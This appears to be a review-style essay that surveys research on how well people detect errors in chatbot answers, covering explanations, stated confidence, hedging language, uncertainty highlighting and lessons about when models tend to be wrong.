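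Models readily supply a "because" since they learn the form of explanations from human writing along with the content, as Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* People who write "because" usually have a reason to offer, so a model learns to put something plausible after it. The paper also argues that models only appear to reason their way to explanations. It offers no measurements, and that stronger claim is hard to reconcile with models that solve unpublished physics problems. The narrower point requires only that a sentence with a false reason can look exactly like one with a true reason.

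### Wrong more often, or only harder to check?

There is no good evidence that explanations from current models are wrong more often than their other claims. To find out, experts would have to check every fact and every causal link in ordinary explanations from leading 2026 models. No such study seems to exist for medicine, science or teaching. CLEAR-3K compares the two, but only for small models from 2025 or earlier, and finds that false causal links are harder for them to reject than false facts. In HalluWorld, whether explanations are wrong more often depends on the task.

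The newsroom study can't settle it either. Most of the errors it found were about interpretation, but that is a share of errors, not an error rate. Suppose a model's answers contain eight false facts and two false links, and a newer model's answers to the same questions contain one of each. The number of false links has halved, but their share of the errors has risen from 20% to 50%. As models get better at names and numbers, bad explanations may seem like a growing problem even as they become rarer.

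People can probably trust a leading model on a well-known idea with a settled explanation. The model is likely to be wrong less often about why the sky is blue than about the dimensions of a little-known painting. The risk is greater when people extend the same trust to an explanation of a single event. "Why did this town lose its fishing fleet?" sounds like "How do railways affect fishing towns?", but its answer may not be in any text available to the model. Both kinds of explanation are harder to check than a name or a date.

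### Why readers seldom notice

People tend to overestimate how well they understand the way things work. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the *illusion of explanatory depth* in 2002. They asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again. Many discovered that they couldn't explain what they thought they knew, and the ratings fell.

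The ratings fell much less when the subject was the capitals of countries, and hardly at all for the plots of films or for procedures such as baking biscuits. People notice when they can't name a capital. With a lock, they can picture the key and the bolt, and can easily mistake this for knowing how the key moves the bolt. They also seldom have to explain a lock to anyone, so they rarely discover that they can't.

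These experiments tested what people thought of their own knowledge, not how they judged a chatbot's answers. But the same illusion would make a false step in an explanation easy to miss. Someone who reads the popular account of how wings work recognises the curved top, the fast air and the low pressure, and may mistake that recognition for understanding. To notice the error, they would have to ask why the air passing above the wing should reach the back edge at the same time as the air passing below. Readers may be less likely to ask this when the explanation is long, since people tend to be more confident in longer explanations.

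Checking an explanation can make a reader more confident in a mistake. The first four statements about the wing are true or nearly so, and a reader who checks them will have more confidence in the fifth, which is wrong. Searching for the whole explanation might lead to a page that repeats the mistake. A passenger also won't discover the mistake by flying, whereas a programmer can see when code fails to run.

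A better check is to ask what else would be true if the explanation were right. If air speeds up over a wing because the top is longer, a plane shouldn't be able to fly upside down. If a harbour town lost its fleet because its railway closed, the boats should have left after the last train, and similar towns that kept their railway should have kept more of their boats.

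## Answers that sound right or sound wrong

The most common rule of thumb is probably to check an answer when something about it seems off. Many users in the surveys and experiments on trust described doing this. Unlike the rules about numbers, citations or recent events, it applies to any type of claim. It works if false answers tend to sound worse than true ones and readers can notice the difference.

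### How well people judge a model's answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people in the US and three models that are now old. Working from memory, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of school and professional knowledge, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each was right. In the first experiment, every answer came with the model's usual explanation.

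A model also has its own confidence, which users don't normally see. Before it answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, and the researchers took the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

Suppose that a model answers four questions and gets two of them right.

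| Answer | Right or wrong | Model's confidence | Reader's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 90% | 90% |
| B | Right | 60% | 80% |
| C | Wrong | 70% | 85% |
| D | Wrong | 20% | 85% |

The *calibration gap* is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence in them. Here the reader's average confidence is 85% and the model's is 60%, so the gap is 25 percentage points. Only half the answers are right, so the reader is overconfident by 35 points and the model by 10.

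The *discrimination gap* is the difference between how well people and the model tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Each score is the share of pairs, one right answer and one wrong, in which the right answer has the higher confidence. The model orders three of the four pairs correctly (all but the pair B and C), for a score of 0.75. The reader orders two correctly, for a score of 0.5, which is no better than guessing, so the gap is 0.25.

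Steyvers and colleagues measured calibration in more detail than in this example. They grouped answers by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right, so that overconfidence in some answers couldn't cancel out underconfidence in others.

A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on the other. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

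People overestimated how often the models were right, and they were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination scores were only 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence. Some of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and participants had no way to know that. But this doesn't explain the low discrimination scores.

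Even the models' scores are too low to filter out most errors without losing many right answers. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model is wrong 25% of the time and its confidence scores 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding its least certain answers, it would also have to withhold 52% of its right ones. With a score of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%. A reader with a score of 0.6 who ignored every doubtful answer would presumably lose even more right ones.

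### Length and tone

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length and tone of the explanations. Long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest replies contained only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". The longer the explanation, the more confident people were that the answer was right, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average score on this was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest replies.

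Tone also had a strong effect. People were most confident after "I am sure", less so after "I am somewhat sure" and least after "I am not sure". Every question appeared with all three tones, so tone was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

They then estimated what would happen if the model's tone matched its confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two already matched, for example where "I am not sure" came with a low probability. Both gaps were narrower in those ratings. This was a simulation, and no participant used a chatbot that consistently hedged this way.

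When the tone of the model's answers matched its confidence, participants judged those answers better, but they didn't get more of the multiple-choice questions right themselves. They went along with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. So a reader who doubts an answer but doesn't know the subject has to look it up, because guessing a different one doesn't help.

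### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight yes-or-no or two-choice questions each. Participants saw an answer to every question from "Theta", an invented AI system whose replies the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity in mid-2024. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

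| What came with the answer | People who agreed when it was right | People who agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people had little to go on except whether the answer sounded right, and they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. About 60% of the answers they rejected were right. The questions were ones that fewer than half the people in a pilot study could answer, so many of the true answers were surprising. This makes the result a poor guide to everyday questions, but it does show that someone who distrusts whatever sounds odd will also reject odd things that are true.

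Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was wrong, about two thirds of participants wanted to ask one if the answer had no explanation or sources, but only 28% did if it came with an explanation.

Sources had a more useful effect, since they made people less likely to accept wrong answers. Acceptance of right answers rose slightly, but that could be due to chance. The sources were relevant and mostly accurate, which readers can't count on with a real chatbot. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. When Theta was wrong and participants opened a source, they got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they had sources but didn't open any.

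Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes the share just under half. People still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Some of this difference may come from the three questions, because the researchers hadn't planned the contradictions.

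Contradictions can also appear between replies. In an earlier study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. One participant asked whether Tesla's first car came out before Dropbox was founded, and noticed that ChatGPT first dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant kept asking and eventually reached the right answer.

Some of these participants treated agreement between replies as a good sign, which is riskier. In September 2026, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues gave 99 trivia questions to Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash, apparently without web search, and asked each question three more times (*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, 2026). Sonnet 5 got eight questions wrong and gave the same wrong answer every time on two of them. DeepSeek Flash did so on four of its nine errors.

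### Small errors and absurd ones

An older experiment, *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), measured how large an error has to be before people notice it. In January 2024, 419 people rated answers from GPT-3.5 from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Some answers were true, and the researchers had told the model to make others slightly or grossly false. When the right answer was white, the slightly false version gave a pale violet hue, and the grossly false one gave neon green and mentioned a secret kept by space agencies.

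On average, participants rated true answers highest (3.99), slightly false ones lower (3.21) and grossly false ones lowest (2.43). But they rated only 29% of the slightly false answers and 53% of the grossly false ones as inaccurate. (An "unsure" rating counted as a failure to spot the error.) Their stated reasons for doubting an answer included claims they couldn't verify, errors of logic and a lack of common sense.

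Half the participants saw a warning that the answers might contain inaccurate information. They spotted 32% of the slightly false answers and 57% of the grossly false ones, compared with 25% and 48% among those who saw no warning. The warning didn't lower their ratings of true answers, so it made them better at telling true answers from false ones, not just more suspicious.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (*Catch Me if You Search*, 2025) repeated the experiment with 560 people and newer models (GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1), and tested whether web search results help. One group saw only the answers, another also saw the top three Google results for the question, and people in the third ran their own Google searches. The table shows each group's average ratings on the same five-point scale.

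| Group | True answers | Slightly false answers | Grossly false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Three results provided | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search made people more sceptical of false answers, and searching for themselves also made them trust true answers more. About 91% of the searches returned at least one correct answer, but people still rated slightly false answers above the midpoint of 3. People who enjoy difficult thinking were more confident in their ratings of every kind of answer, but were better than others only at recognising gross errors.

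The group without search results also found false answers more believable than unwarned participants did in 2024, when the ratings were 3.29 for slightly false answers and 2.56 for grossly false ones. Newer models may write more convincing falsehoods, but the instructions for producing them had also changed. The errors in both experiments were deliberate, and a model's ordinary mistakes probably look less strange than neon green. A heart-rate threshold of 175 instead of 170, last year's amount for a parking fine and a false causal link between two true facts all sound like correct answers.

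Readers who know the subject can do better, as the academics did when a summary clashed with a paper they remembered. But Steyvers and colleagues found that participants who expected to do well on a topic were not clearly better at judging GPT-3.5's answers than those who didn't (scores of 0.60 and 0.58). This suggests that a reader with a casual interest in a subject shouldn't rely on noticing mistakes about it. It doesn't show that expertise is useless, because few of the participants were real experts.

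### Whether a model's stated confidence works better

Readers who can't judge an answer by how it sounds might look for signs of doubt from the model, such as "probably" or "I think". These hedges can help, provided they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study in which 210 people judged an AI's replies to instructions for placing puzzle pieces. People gave correct and incorrect moves the same ratings on average when the replies were generic, but rated correct moves 28 points higher than incorrect ones on a 100-point scale when the replies were hedged. The difference was only 9 points in a "self-hedged" version, in which the AI apparently chose its own hedges.

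Models' hedges seem to be crude signals of their confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the new answers contradicted the sentence. Average confidence varied little from one hedge to another, typically by about 16% of the mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For most models, much of the consistent difference was between hedged and unhedged sentences. Readers therefore have some reason to notice whether a sentence is hedged, but little reason to distinguish "likely" from "possibly".

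Readers also disagree about what hedges mean. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked native speakers of seven languages how confident an AI seemed when it used various expressions. A typical reader gave a range 22 to 29 percentage points wide for a single expression. Japanese speakers read expressions of high certainty as less certain than speakers of the other six languages did.

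A user can avoid some of this ambiguity by asking for a percentage, but models tend to give percentages that are too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 models from 2024 and 2025 gave an average confidence of 88% but were right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on hard tests and often underconfident on easy ones.

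One test asked models to guess the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and current age, and to state the chance that the guess was close enough. Official US life tables supplied the true chance. When a guess had to be within a year, the models' average confidence was 34%, but the true chance was under 10%. Across all versions of the test, five reasoning models averaged 54% confidence and 54% accuracy, while six ordinary chat models averaged 67% confidence and 53% accuracy.

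The choice of model matters just as much in newer tests. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated chance and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A wrong answer with 90% confidence costs 0.81, and one with 25% confidence costs about 0.06. Someone who guessed among the four options and always gave 25% would score 0.1875 on average, and lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, and five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. (The score also rewards getting more answers right, so it isn't a measure of honest doubt alone.)

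Meyer and colleagues measured how well a model's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, which matters most for deciding which answers to check. On their trivia questions, the discrimination scores were 0.96 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 5. People scored far lower, at 0.6, though with older models and different questions. Both models' scores are close to 0.95, the level at which Yona and colleagues estimate that withholding doubtful answers would lose few correct ones. The models' scores are imprecise, however, because the two made only 17 errors between them.

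Other results on stated confidence are less encouraging. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that an assessment of seven leading models classified the stated confidence of all seven as invalid, and that small models give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. On multiple-choice questions, Terranova and colleagues found that stated percentages were the worst calibrated of four signals, behind hedges, agreement between repeated answers and the model's internal probabilities. Users of commercial chatbots usually can't see internal probabilities. Of the signals they can get easily, a percentage from a strong recent model looks more useful than its tone, but the evidence doesn't support the same conclusion for small models.

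The wording of the request matters too. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers using different but equivalent wordings, between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold. Someone who checked every answer below 80% would have checked a somewhat different set depending on the wording.

A confidence percentage can also be hard to interpret in a longer answer. The researchers asked DeepSeek Flash for five claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence for each claim. The model's average confidence was 92% for the 83 claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% for the five it contradicted. A reader who saw 83% beside a claim would probably find it reassuring unless they knew how high the model's confidence usually was.

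## Whether knowing the type of claim helps people catch errors

Readers often can't tell that an answer is wrong from how it sounds, and they generalize poorly from one answer to the next. Rules based on a model's measured errors might serve them better. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried to produce and teach such rules in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. Their software looked for groups of similar questions where people relied on an AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group in words. People then practised on examples and learned when to use the AI's answer.

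The lessons helped people who used an AI to look for traffic lights in blurred road photos. They were right 77.2% of the time without the lessons and 82.6% with them. But on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, people using GPT-3.5 scored 75.0% without the lessons and 74.4% with them. Both groups had already read a short description of the AI, so the comparison measures only what the lessons added.

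### Whether errors form groups that people can learn

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) investigated why the lessons had failed with a language model. One possible reason was that the model's errors were scattered over too many kinds of question to form a pattern people could learn.

They looked for types of question that a model often got wrong and that made up a sizeable share of its errors. They divided the number of wrong answers by the number of right ones and counted a type as risky if the result was at least 0.5, which is equivalent to an error rate of at least 33%. The school maths problems in the table come from a set of 4,900, sorted by the skill they require.

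| Model and questions | Risky types | Share of the model's errors in those types |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MMLU maths | 5 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU health | 2 | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 5 | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o, school maths | 1 | 11.2% |

Risky types exist, but some are more useful to know about than others. All five MMLU maths subjects were risky for GPT-3.5, which supports a rule against using it for maths but doesn't help anyone decide which maths questions to give it. For GPT-4o, 89% of errors on school maths fell outside the one risky type, so even knowing that type perfectly would not prepare someone for them.

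The researchers then tested whether automatic methods could rediscover the risky types. A language model scored each method's descriptions from 1 to 5, where 4 meant that a description captured the main idea and 3 that it missed important details. One method showed GPT-4o the questions a model had got wrong and asked what they had in common. It scored as high as 4.47, though its results varied a lot between models. Mozannar and colleagues' method never scored above 3.25. For abstract algebra, it produced a description about "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which could fit almost any hard maths question. Vague descriptions like this may be one reason the original lessons didn't help.

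### Expecting an error without being able to fix it

Stringham and colleagues also suspected that the original experiment had measured the wrong thing. They recruited 20 people, mainly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, and asked each of them whether they would use the AI on 20 MMLU questions, wouldn't use it or were uncertain. Participants then took lessons based on Mozannar and colleagues' descriptions and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 did better the second time, and the average improvement was large compared with the differences between people (Cohen's d = 0.88). The study had no control group, so some of the gain could come from seeing the questions twice.

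Much of the gain may also have come from participants learning to recognise when the lessons didn't apply, rather than getting better at anticipating errors. Some questions matched none of the lessons, and the expected response to these was "uncertain". Nobody gave that response before the lessons, but 63% did afterwards. These questions appear to have made up five of the 20. If so, they alone would have raised the average score by about 16 percentage points. The total gain was 20 points for people without graduate training in computer science and 11 points for those with it.

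A rule can help people on some subjects and mislead them on others. Scores rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, which the lessons covered explicitly, but fell from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios. Participants had learned that GPT-3.5 did well on sociology. Stringham and colleagues suggest that participants mistakenly applied this to moral questions too.

Stringham and colleagues didn't measure the joint accuracy of person and model again, so the finding that lessons left it unchanged still comes from the 2023 experiment. Both results can be true, because someone who correctly expects an error still has to find the right answer. In the 2023 experiment, people working alone got 52.8% of the MMLU questions right and GPT-3.5 got 72.9%. A model is still right two times in three on a type that only just counts as risky, so a person with a 53% chance of finding the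 answer alone would do better to accept the model's answer, even knowing that the type is risky. Knowing this is more useful to someone who can look the answer up.

### General lessons about how chatbots fail

Instead of listing risky types of claim, a teacher could explain more generally why chatbots make mistakes. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short text of this kind on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of them wrong. Those who had read the text accepted 49% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 56% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 37% of the right suggestions, compared with 19% in the control group. The text seems to have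 made students more suspicious without making them better at spotting errors, although the sample was small.

A longer, more practical lesson had better results. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15. Of these, 76 had attended a two-hour workshop where they practised judging a chatbot's answers and deciding whether to ask again. Two days later, all 116 used a chatbot on six science problems, some with suggested questions that left out important information. When pupils used one of these incomplete questions, those from the workshop asked a follow-up question 59% of the time and the others 28%. Workshop pupils also judged the answers better and produced slightly better final work.

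The researchers assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, and 27 pupils who attended it missed the test, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The workshop taught pupils to notice inadequate answers but did not teach them to check facts against outside sources.

### Marking the doubtful parts of an answer

Software could mark the parts of an answer that are most likely to be wrong, so that readers don't have to remember any rules. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared three ways of doing this with 192 US adults, 48 in each of four groups. Participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions using prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. They could also open the links in an answer or search the web.

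One group saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer. Another saw individual words shaded red, darker where the model had been less sure. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty. The last group saw no uncertainty information.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Questions answered correctly |
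|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Diagram of arguments | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Individual words | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

None of the displays made people more accurate. Shading individual words made them agree with the AI more, although only half of its answers were correct. Readers may have assumed that the unshaded words were safe. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating uncertainty about parts of an answer, warns that users may think someone has checked the unmarked text.

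People who saw the diagram, by contrast, opened links on 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the group shown no uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They weren't more likely to agree with the AI, so they may have treated studying the diagram as a way of checking the answer. This is discouraging for explanations in particular, because a diagram of which statements support a conclusion seems a natural way to expose a false explanation.

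The experiment doesn't show whether the level of detail caused these differences, because the displays also looked very different and used different measures. The shading was based on the probabilities of individual words, while the other two displays used numbers the model gave when asked. The questions were also hard enough that checking the answers didn't always help. One participant reported verifying answers carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the questions right.

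### Labels that people want

In a May 2025 survey of 1,000 US chatbot users, reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot is unsure about a health question. Yet asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among their least common ways of checking an answer. In interviews with eight users, some took a confidence percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to mean the proportion of the answer that was accurate, and one believed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its work.

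The researchers then showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Each person saw one answer, either right or wrong, with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, some combination of these, or nothing extra. The labels showed high or low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

Among people who saw some indication of confidence, those shown high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for those shown low confidence. Average ratings were also 3.77 for right answers and 3.62 for wrong ones. The meaningless confidence label therefore made the same small difference to ratings, 0.15 points, as whether the answer was right. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer had a detectable effect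 on their trust.

The experiment used screenshots, which people couldn't click on, so it didn't measure whether labels led them to check claims. A label might still prompt someone to look up a drug dose even if it hardly changes a rating. Inaccurate labels also damage people's trust, which fell further when a wrong answer came with high confidence than when it came with low confidence.

### The display that works and the one people prefer

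Marks in the text did help people in an experiment reported in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026). Twelve people answered quiz questions about fictional companies' internal documents. The researchers gave them AI-written answers, planted errors in some, and let them open the original documents. Each person used four displays, with 20 AI-written answers per display and three quiz questions per AI-written answer.

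Participants got 78.1% of the quiz questions right with no highlighting. Highlighting suspicious sentences in a single colour raised this to 84.4%. Using one colour for sentences that contradicted the documents and another for sentences the documents didn't support raised it to 87.5%. When the display also explained each highlight, the score was 86.9%. Participants did clearly better with each of the three displays than with no highlighting, but the differences between the two-colour display and the other two could be due to chance.

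Participants still tended to rank displays with more information as more useful. They opened the documents about 12 times per 20 answers with the two-colour display and 9 times when it included explanations. The evidence that explanations reduced checking is weak, but some participants said the explanations saved them effort or let them answer immediately. A developer who asks users which display they find most helpful could therefore choose one that does not improve accuracy and may discourage checking.

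The marks probably helped because they were accurate. GPT-5 had compared every sentence with the documents, and it flagged all 104 sentences with errors and wrongly flagged only 19 of the other 501. It had also written the answers, which may have made the errors easier for it to find. In a later test, the researchers reversed the labels on half of another 20 answers. Participants got 78.6% of the quiz questions right with reversed labels and 90.0% with normal ones, though the questions weren't the same.

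In the medical experiment, by contrast, the marks reflected the model's own confidence, which can be high when the model is wrong. A mark based on a comparison with a source gives readers information that the model's confidence doesn't. The tasks also differed in other ways. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested similar aids on law-school admission questions and numerical estimates, and warns that results from one task may not carry over to another. Outside an experiment, there may also be no document that settles the claim.

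### Whether the rules expire

A fixed list of risky claims may be out of date when the next model is released. On the same school maths problems, GPT-3.5 had five risky types and GPT-4o had one. Both models are now old, and someone who still avoided chatbots for elementary maths because of what they had learned about GPT-3.5 would be rejecting mostly correct answers.

One reply is that people should learn the causes of errors, because some causes change more slowly than error rates. Newer models can recall more facts, but without search they still can't recall one that was missing from their training text. Web pages with outdated rules stay online whichever model is used. A reader who understands these causes can ask where a new model could have got a claim, even without knowing the model's error rate.

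It is plausible that knowing the type of claim helps people catch errors, but there is little evidence for it. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026) compares 162 students' explanations of chatbot errors before and after lessons on how models work. Mentions of misconceptions fell from 37 to 10. This shows that the students understood models better, but not that they were better at checking answers. In Puppart and Aru's study, students still accepted about half the wrong suggestions after reading how ChatGPT generates text. Knowledge of what causes errors can also go out of date. One of the misconceptions was that the model searches the web, which many chatbots now do.

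No study here taught people the causes of one model's errors and then tested them on a later model. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes giving the public simple reports on how AI systems are likely to perform, which developers could update with each release. But even an up-to-date list of a few risky types of claim would miss errors outside those types, and most of GPT-4o's errors were outside them. Lowering the threshold for calling a type risky would cover more errors, but people would have more rules to remember and more correct answers to check.
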